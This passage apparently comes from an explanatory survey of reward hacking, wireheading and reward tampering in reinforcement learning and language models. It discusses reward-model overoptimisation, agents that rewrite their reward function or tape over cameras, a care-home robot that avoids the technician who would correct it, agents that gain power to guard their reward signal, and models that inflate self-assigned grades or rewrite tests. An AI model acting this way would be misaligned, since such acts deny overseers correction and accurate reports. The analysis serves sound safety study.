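Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard. When they optimised a proxy made from revenue and engagement quality, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell. Optimising any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss. These results come from formulas the researchers chose, not from a real platform, so they don't add evidence for the theorem.

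The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the reward never changes, that optimisation continues to its limit, and that every attribute competes with every other. Developers usually stop optimising much earlier, and some attributes may improve together. For example, driving slowly might protect both pedestrians and fragile parcels. To that extent, a reward for deliveries would protect pedestrians without mentioning them. The theorem applies better when no such overlaps remain.

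Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the agent keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The robot would then stop at 80 and 20, before doing any damage. But the agent has to know which attributes to keep unchanged, and there may be very many.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. When the robot spends 80 units of effort on deliveries and 20 on the bystander, one more unit adds about 0.05 to the true value if it goes to the bystander and about 0.01 if it goes to deliveries, so the designer should reward the bystander's welfare for a while. Repeating this in small steps can bring the robot close to 50 and 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step is an improvement if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and doesn't stop her from changing the reward. The designer also has to notice that the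 bystander is losing out and find a way to measure the bystander's welfare.

### Could a proxy ever be safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when an incomplete proxy is harmless. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies where the first has a higher expected return under the proxy and the second has a higher expected return under the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

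One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. It sometimes scores two plans equally when the owner prefers one, but it never ranks the plan the owner likes less above the other.

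That holds only if the robot must either always or never clean a given room. If it can choose at random, it could clean only the attic every day, for 1 point under both rewards. Or it could clean the kitchen every day and the attic with 90% probability, for an average of 0.9 points under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy then ranks cleaning only the attic higher, although the true reward ranks it lower.

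Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all stochastic policies (those that may randomise), some change of policy will raise the expected return on one of the proxy and true rewards while lowering it on the other, unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Expected return therefore rises steadily in one direction across the space of these frequencies. If the proxy and true returns rise in different directions, there is always a step that increases one and decreases the other.

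With a finite list of policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, showing that it fails when the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. The result is of little practical use, because designers rarely have a short list of policies, and an unhackable proxy can still miss much of what matters.

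The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any reversal between two policies, however slight the loss, and ignores whether training would ever move from one to the other. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies, but many hackable proxies may still be good enough, especially if the agent optimises them only a little.

An agent with a perfect reward can still be unsafe if its model of the world is wrong. For example, a robot whose reward takes full account of injuries will still choose to drive straight at pedestrians if its model predicts that they always jump aside. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for agents that plan with a learned model of what their actions will cause. When the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, almost any error in the model reverses the ranking of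 some pair of policies. For finite lists of policies, the paper finds no general guarantee like the one for rewards, but it does derive a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the errors exceed a chosen size.

Laidlaw and colleagues set a weaker requirement in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that the designer is content with, and assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this definition. In the effort example, if the reference is 20 and 20, then 99 and 1 counts as hacking but 95 and 5 does not.

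This definition leads to a remedy in which the agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The strength of the penalty is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 needs a strength of 0.44σ, nearly half of what a completely uncorrelated proxy would need, and one with a correlation of 0.99 needs 0.14σ.

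The penalty applies to the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes there, not just to how it chooses at each step. A robot that makes one unusual turn into a playground and then drives normally has hardly changed its choices, but it now spends the day among small children. In several environments known to produce reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues got more true reward with this penalty than with the standard one on choices. But the designer needs an estimate of r, which is hard to get when she can't measure the true reward. The penalty also doesn't help people whom the reference policy already treats badly.

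### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conclude that any optimised AI agent will neglect the dimensions of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. They borrow a model from the economics of employment, in which workers put effort into the tasks their employer can measure and neglect the others. An AI agent likewise has limited effort to divide among many dimensions of quality, and its evaluation covers only some of them.

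In this model, the agent acts partly on its evaluation and partly on the designer's purpose, which it has to some extent made its own. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. If a dimension has true weight w and reward weight r, the agent acts as though the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation doesn't cover the dimension, r is 0 and the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

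If the delivery robot's true weights and its reward weight on deliveries all equal 1, and λ is 0.8, the robot gives deliveries a weight of 1 and the bystander a weight of 0.2, so it splits its effort between them about 83 to 17. The true value is then 7.24, which is below the best possible 7.82, as the theorem predicts, but well above the starting value of 5.99. Wang and Huang prove that training falls short of the ideal, which is compatible with it leaving everyone better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict a disaster, but their theorem requires stronger conditions.

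The theorem's conclusion also depends mostly on the assumption about coverage. Wang and Huang argue that a scalar score covers just one dimension, in reply to the objection that one overall score could evaluate everything. Their equations don't require this. If the reward gives every dimension its true weight, the agent's weights are correct too, and it makes the best choice. For example, the score ln a + ln b is one number and covers both deliveries and the bystander. Getting all the weights right may be very hard, but that practical difficulty doesn't follow from the theorem.

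A second result concerns agents that use software tools. Each tool can go wrong by itself and each pair can go wrong in combination, so 10 tools may have 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools may have 5,050. If developers' evaluation effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share they cover falls towards zero. The arithmetic seems right, but the further claim that hacking therefore becomes more severe relies on a link between coverage and severity that the first theorem doesn't establish. Many of the uncovered combinations may hardly matter. Wang and Huang propose testing the claim by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that no one rewards, but they report no such experiment. They also conjecture that a capable enough agent will start to degrade its own evaluation, which they acknowledge they haven't proved.

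*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of language models, attributes the problem to compression. A reward reduces the many aspects of human aims such as truthfulness and safety to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark. Training then searches intensively for easy ways to score highly, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other in ways that can preserve their shared blind spots. The survey calls this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis and uses it to organise known cases, from padded answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests they have to pass, but does not prove it.

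A score does harm when it gives the same number to outcomes that differ in worth, which is much more likely when one of the outcomes affects somebody the evaluator never hears from. Compressing different situations into one number is harmless if they are equally good. In the effort example, the true value is 7.38 both for 80 and 20 and for 40 and 40, and the designer regards these two quite different situations as equally good.

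### Language models and their reward models

The best-known measurements of how optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao and colleagues wanted to compare a reward model with the preferences it had learned from. Because collecting human judgements is expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from the labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked how both reward models scored its answers.

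To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score first rose with the divergence and then fell, while the proxy score was higher than the gold score and the gap between them grew. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

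where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and on how much data it learned from. The score peaks when ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the curve looks like this.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 25.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
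| 10.0 | 100.0 | −1.51 |

Larger language models started from a higher gold score and gained less from the optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. In this set-up, adding a penalty on the KL divergence, as developers commonly do, kept the model closer to its starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it. The experiment measured only how far the proxy departed from the gold model, which was itself a substitute for people. Any gap between the gold model and real human interests would be additional.

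Later work found the same curve in some training methods that adjust a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that results from these methods also fit Gao and colleagues' formula, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to reward long answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies often took the proxy as given, without examining how much divergence a particular set of preference data can support. A developer who knew this could stop before the peak.

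Newer reward models still make the kind of mistake that such optimisation can exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one containing a deliberate flaw. About two thirds concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, a language model inserted a single flaw without changing the length or structure, and law students checked the result. Eight open reward models then scored answers to held-out test questions.

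Each reward model scored the sound answer higher in, on average, between 67.5% and 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Results were much worse for particular flaws. When the flawed answer lacked appropriate caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. Training a language model on those scores would reward it for sounding more certain than it should, which would harm people who relied on its advice. Larger models were not always better, as one with 20 billion parameters had a lower average than one with 3 billion.

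Liu and colleagues partly repaired this by removing the directions associated with a few chosen flaws from each reward model's final layer. On those flaws, the models' preference for sound answers rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But the repair needs examples of each flaw, so it protects best against flaws that someone has already found. The benchmark also scores prepared answers, so it doesn't show how quickly a language model would find the same weaknesses in training.

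### A wrong reward or a wrong generalisation?

An agent can also behave badly when its reward is correct. A robot might be penalised correctly for hurting people but meet only standing adults during training. It could then learn to wait for anything tall that moves, and later run into a child in a pushchair. The reward function would penalise that collision, so the error is in how the robot generalised. Wang, Tian and colleagues list "goal misgeneralisation", the name for this failure, among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. It is better to keep the two apart because they need different fixes. If the reward function gives the bad behaviour a high score, the reward is wrong.

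By this test, the rewards in this section's results were wrong. They include the judge described earlier, which gave high marks to answers claiming to have followed all instructions. They also include rewards written by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from the task.

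A designer can get the reward wrong by giving as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being neither. The agent's best policy is then to stay by the water and drink. Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. The study checked the best policy for each reward against the task, so a failure to learn can't explain the result. The result also shows that a reward can fail even when the designer knows the task exactly and nobody's interests are hard to measure.

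With learned reward models, the two failures can occur together. Gao and colleagues' language model did what its reward model scored highly, but the reward model had learned from a limited set of examples and probably misjudged answers unlike any it had seen. The reward model's wrong generalisation then became a wrong reward for the language model. More varied comparisons might help with both failures, provided they include the people whom the answers affect. For the robot and the pushchair, a better reward function would change nothing, because the existing one already counts the child; the robot needs to encounter children in training.

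## When does an agent pursue the reward signal itself?

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a button to send an electric current into their own brains through an implanted electrode. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. The term "wireheading", which computer scientists use for seizing control of the reward signal or its source, comes from such experiments.

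Researchers implanted the electrodes in the rats, which learned what the button did by pressing it. An artificial agent might likewise start wireheading by accident. It might also work out that its reward comes from a particular piece of hardware and try to find it. Researchers disagree mainly about the second possibility.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks which kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves. It imagines a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that lets the agent alter its observations however it likes. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, so the results concern the best way to pursue a given goal, not how existing programs behave.

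The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may do this before it is certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box at the latest once its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% when r is 0.6.

Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it shows itself the observations that count as success. Another tries to predict what it will observe next, so it uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. The problem therefore also affects agents that do not seek reward. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box. It would learn nothing from observations it had written itself, but it would also be interested in people only as a source of surprises.

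Ring and Orseau compare the first agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and see the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward. They also consider an environment that can alter the agent's program. Under reasonable conditions, the agent with the box then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

### What the box is worth

Suppose a robot in a care home earns 0.6 points per step for helping the residents. The computer that calculates its reward is in a locked cupboard. Getting inside takes ten steps, during which the robot earns nothing, but afterwards it can give itself 1 point per step forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − γ), so helping the residents forever is worth 0.6/0.01 = 60 points. Getting into the cupboard is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 1/0.01 ≈ 90 points, because the reward starts ten steps later.

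Helping: 0.6 / 0.01 = 60

Cupboard: 0.99¹⁰ × 1 / 0.01 ≈ 90

A robot that chooses by expected return goes to the cupboard and stops helping the residents. It would stay with them if the discount factor γ were below about 0.95. At 0.9, for example, the expected return is 6 for helping and only 3.5 for going to the cupboard. But a robot that discounts the future that heavily would also neglect any task with a distant reward.

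Increasing the reward for the residents' welfare does little good, because the robot gets the maximum reward from the cupboard however the reward function treats residents. Helping would have to earn more than 0.9 points per step to compete. The designer could instead penalise the robot for opening the cupboard door, before it can change anything. The penalty would have to exceed 33 points, or almost 400 if γ were 0.999, and it would work only if the robot couldn't find another way in.

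### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

The robot could also leave the computer alone and tape a picture of contented residents over its camera. Everitt and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of reward tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could set its own score from inside the game. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function unchanged but gives it false information. Their hypothetical example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

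A better reward function would fix ordinary reward hacking, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can replace the function or blindfold it.

### When the agent can't trust its reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that suspecting a corrupt reward signal does little on its own to protect an agent. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward, which the agent never sees, and an observed reward. A corruption function, which may work differently in each state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

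"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the truth. If the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, a robot that observes high reward for standing in the shower has no better reason to trust the reward it observes for baking cakes.

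Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a signal that can be wrong in any way carries no information. Their next result is more troubling. It assumes only a few corrupt states, perhaps just two, and an agent that can move freely between states that mostly have high true rewards. In the worst case, an agent with 100 risky states to choose from still loses 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step in the long run. Under a mild condition on its initial beliefs, this is true even of an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the signal only as evidence of it. For example, the robot can learn about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where the signal overstates that reward.

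The robot would do better if it could learn about the shower elsewhere, such as by hearing a person's judgement of it in the kitchen. If at most two states are corrupt, five independent viewpoints on the shower are enough, since at least three must be right. In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states, or from a single state known to be safe. This assumes that errors come from the state where the agent receives the information, so a majority vote will not correct a mistake shared by the people giving the judgements.

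### Scoring the future by the present reward function

Another remedy changes how the agent plans. Instead of predicting the reward it will receive under each plan, as a standard agent does, the redesigned agent predicts the states each plan leads to and scores them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this remedy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

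The care-home robot's present function gives 0.6 points for a step spent helping and nothing for a step spent in a cupboard. The robot can foresee that the new function would give 1 point per step, but it no longer uses that number to plan. The table includes two other plans. Taping a picture over the camera also takes ten steps without reward, after which the present function gives 1 point per step. Pouring drinks that nobody wants gives 0.8 points per step because of a mistake in the function.

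| Plan | Reward the robot would receive | Present function, reading the camera | Present function, reading the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the residents | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a picture over the camera | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Pour unwanted drinks | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Scoring outcomes with the present reward function removes the robot's reason to rewrite that function, but if the function reads the camera, the picture is still worth 90. The last column uses Bill Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward function reads the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that has taped up a picture knows that there are no contented residents behind it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading and acknowledges that it depends on an accurate model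 of the world. However, an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as failing to recognise a dangerous object. The designer must also identify which of the robot's internal states represent a contented resident, or the robot may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

Neither change stops the robot from pouring the drinks, because its present function scores pouring them above helping. A robot that plans by its present function may also resist having the mistake corrected. If a technician fixed the function, the robot would go back to helping, which the present function scores at 60 instead of 80, so the robot has a reason to avoid the technician.

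Everitt and colleagues show the same thing in a small grid world. The user wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function by standing on certain squares. A standard agent does best by making the function reward both objects and collecting both. A second agent evaluates plans with its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent also evaluates plans with its current function, but plans as if that function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

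The third design is probably better for the care home, since the staff can still fix mistakes. But its indifference also means it won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage. The proofs assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the residents could read the function, the robot might have a reason to change it to look trustworthy. These results describe what an ideal planner would have reason to do, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms as the next step.

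### Why an advanced agent might intervene

All this assumes that the agent already has a reward function it can apply to imagined futures, but many agents must learn from experience what their reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will end up pursuing the reward signal itself. In an article for the AI news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees.

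The first assumption is that the agent builds a model of how its actions affect its reward, since it can't plan without one. Two explanations fit everything it has experienced so far. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

The next assumption is that the agent has no strong built-in conviction about such details, so it considers both explanations plausible. It must also be rational enough to test them if the test risks little reward. For example, it might put a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera.

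Judging by the figures for the care-home robot, such a test could easily be worthwhile. Suppose the robot gives up one step's reward to run the test, and a successful result would lead it from a plan worth 60 to one worth 90. The test is then worthwhile if the robot gives the camera explanation a probability of just 2%, or about 0.15% with γ at 0.999. A designer who wanted to prevent the test through the robot's initial beliefs would have to make them very firm.

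When the agent does the test, its reward depends on the sheet of paper in front of the camera. That rules out the first explanation, so the agent then tries to maximise what the camera sees. Any such experiment would give the same result, because the reward does come through the camera. In the 2022 paper's terms, the agent can't separate a message from what the message refers to. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

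The remaining assumptions are that the agent can gain enough power and that it would beat humans in a contest for resources. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, or from people who might switch it off. Cohen and Hutter conclude that, under these assumptions, no energy would be left for people to live on.

These last assumptions are the most speculative. For a robot with γ at 0.99, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing all future reward is worth only a hundredth of a point. But a robot that already gets the maximum reward has nothing more to gain from other activities, so even a hundredth of a point may be enough to keep it building defences. Even if the assumptions about power are wrong, the robot in the cupboard still does nothing for the residents.

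Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people, and agents that infer goals from human behaviour, but they have concerns about each.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner replies that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. If reward only strengthens whatever led to it, a network doesn't need to represent reward, let alone pursue it. A robot rewarded for helping residents might come to care about the residents rather than the reward.

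Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to have more descendants, yet many people use contraception. By analogy, an agent trained on reward might not pursue reward. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether this analogy is strong enough to remove the worry that it will. One weakness is that evolution can't correct a person during her lifetime, whereas developers can keep adjusting a network every time it misses some reward.

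A simple learner shows how Turner could be right. Suppose the care-home robot has never been in the cupboard and gives it a value of 0, while it values its usual rounds at 60, so it doesn't go in. If it wanders in while exploring, it receives 1 point and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it has just experienced. This raises the cupboard's value to 0.1, which is too little to make the robot stay. At this learning rate, it would have to spend about 900 steps inside before its estimate passed 60. But a robot with a good model of its own hardware could work out how much reward the cupboard gives without going in, and Cohen and colleagues have this kind of agent in mind.

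An agent may not want reward even when it knows how much it could get. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, gives the example of people who avoid addictive drugs. Someone may be quite sure that heroin would feel better than anything else in her life and still not want to take it. The reward would come only after she took the drug, so she decides by what she values now, such as her children and her work. She can foresee that the drug would make her neglect both. The expected pleasure counts only as much as she already cares about pleasure. Olds and Milner's rats couldn't judge the button this way, because by the time they knew what it did, it had already changed what they wanted.

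In this case the value function outweighs the reward because the person can judge the plan before trying it, nobody makes her try it, and her values are attached to things in the world. If an agent's model of the world includes its own reward signal, learning may attach value to the signal as well, and then the agent will want to wirehead. Some people live mainly for pleasure, and some who meant to avoid a drug become addicted after trying it once or twice. By contrast with the person here, artificial agents are often made to explore by their developers, and training may repeat the same temptation thousands of times.

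The drug case shows that learning from reward doesn't always produce a desire for reward. It is weaker evidence about any particular artificial agent, which might value almost anything. A person who avoids heroin is protecting her present values from change, but a robot that did the same might avoid the technician who came to correct its mistakes.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly ask language models to judge their own answers, and a model can easily control its reward if that judgement counts towards it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence.

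Each model was trained under three conditions. In the first, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

An agent that grades its own work can give itself full marks without taking any extra steps. Africa and Ting prove that if such an action is always available and gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r, the action is better by at least 1 − r for any discount factor, so making the agent short-sighted does not remove the incentive.

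When Llama's own grade was its reward, its reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external rewards. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and the model expects less from honest work. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right even as it inflated its grades, so a model can learn a task while exaggerating its success.

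The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect their reward. The link to reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the 0.55 may arise because accuracy was measured by overlap in wording with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low on that measure. On the other two tasks, the models whose grades didn't affect their reward showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too harshly.

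These results show that a model will learn to control its reward when doing so is easy and training rewards it, but they don't settle whether the model pursues reward for its own sake. Training would make high grades more common even if the model had not learned that grades affected its reward. A better test would be to tell a model that had learned to grade honestly that its grade now set its reward, then observe its grades before any further training. If it inflated them immediately, that would be evidence for Cohen's side of the dispute.

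Africa and Ting conclude that, for models of this size, separating grades from reward removes the immediate incentive to wirehead. They worry that more capable models might still inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. Separating grades from reward wouldn't stop such a model, because it would be pursuing a goal beyond the reward for that answer.

A more recent training method checks a model's grades for its own answers against an outside source. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) finds that language models can approximate a separate judge's scores before any special training. The method alternates between two phases. Reinforcement learning changes both the model's answers and its grades for them, and the other phase changes only the grades, moving them towards the judge's scores for the model's latest answers. A few rounds need only about 160 different examples.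 The judge is another language model, so the corrected grades are only as reliable as its scores.

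## Can other people's outcomes be written into the reward?

A designer who wants an agent to treat someone well can add that person's outcome to the agent's reward. In the simplest version, the agent maximises

U = own reward + w × the other's reward,

where the weight w says how much the other counts. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1 counts the other's reward as much as its own. U is still a single number, so the usual training methods work on it. Researchers have mostly tried this in simulated games between several learning agents, where the program that runs the game already holds everyone's reward.

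The effect of weighting another player's reward can be seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player defects, since that brings 1 more point whatever the other does. If an agent gives the other player's points a weight of w, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is better in both cases once w exceeds 1/3. The agent will then cooperate even with someone who defects every time, earning nothing while the other player gets 4 points a round.

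### Prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies a game in which concern for the other player carries less risk of exploitation. Two players each choose to hunt a stag or gather mushrooms. If both hunt the stag, they get 2 points each. Gathering mushrooms always earns 1 point, and a player who hunts the stag alone is gored.

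Suppose a player who is gored loses 4 points. A selfish player should then hunt only if the chance the partner will turn up is at least 83%. Below that, the player picks mushrooms, the partner notices, and both soon stop hunting. A player who counts both rewards equally also considers the partner's loss from being gored alone, so should hunt if the chance is at least 42%. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair learns to hunt together.

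In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, one prosocial agent greatly improved the group's chances when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but had little influence when everybody played with everybody. In a game where the player who worked least determined the result for all five, the group coordinated poorly even when every agent was prosocial.

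Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend making an agent prosocial even if its designer cares only about that agent's own payoff, because a prosocial agent scores more points in Stag Hunts. Such a designer would have no reason to keep the prosocial term in games where it lowers the agent's score, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Rewarding fairness

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a term for inequality instead of a term for the other's reward. For two players, it is

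U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

The first penalty crudely models envy and the second guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one player has 10 points and the other has 4, the richer one's U is 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7 and the poorer one's is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. In their games the agents compare running totals that fade over time, so one apple affects the comparison for many steps and the penalty adds up even when β is small.

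They tested two games with five players. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless a player leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many can destroy a patch permanently. In either game, a player can fine another player 50 points, losing 1 point itself. Selfish learners did badly in both games.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a large total reward, with two of the five regularly clearing the waste. But guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt only worked if nearly everyone had it. In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined those who picked too many, but the fines used up a huge share of what the group gained.

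Neither penalty measures how well anyone is doing. An envious agent can improve its score by making a richer player poorer. Hughes and colleagues observed this in a smaller game, where envious agents pressed a button that removed the other player's apples, even though they gained none themselves. Guilty agents gave away apples, in one version at a loss to themselves. Someone who saw only the healthy orchard in Harvest might have thought the envious agent cared about the group.

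McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed social value orientation, a measure from psychology. It uses an angle to describe how someone likes to divide rewards. The tangent of the angle is the others' average reward divided by one's own. The target angle is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for one that wants equal shares, and 90° for a pure altruist. The agent's reward is its own points minus a weight times the gap between the target angle and the actual one.

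They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table gives average total rewards in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest, with an equality score that is 1 when all agents get the same reward and 0 when one agent gets everything.

| Population | Harvest, total | Harvest, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
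| All want equal shares (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruists (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned far more reward than selfish ones but shared it very unequally, because a few agents ended up eating the apples while the rest worked. Mixed populations avoided most of this inequality. The results for uniform populations come from only four populations of each kind and varied a good deal. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later found in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that mixed orientations also produce varied behaviour in dilemmas with other incentives.

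The agents rewarded for equal shares barely outperformed the selfish ones. One likely reason is that the angle doesn't measure amounts, so everyone getting one apple is as close to 45° as everyone getting a hundred.

### The hungry partner

An agent might fail to help because it doesn't know that someone is in need, or because it knows but has no reason to act. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) separates these possibilities in a simulation based on capuchin monkeys, which will share food with a neighbour through a mesh.

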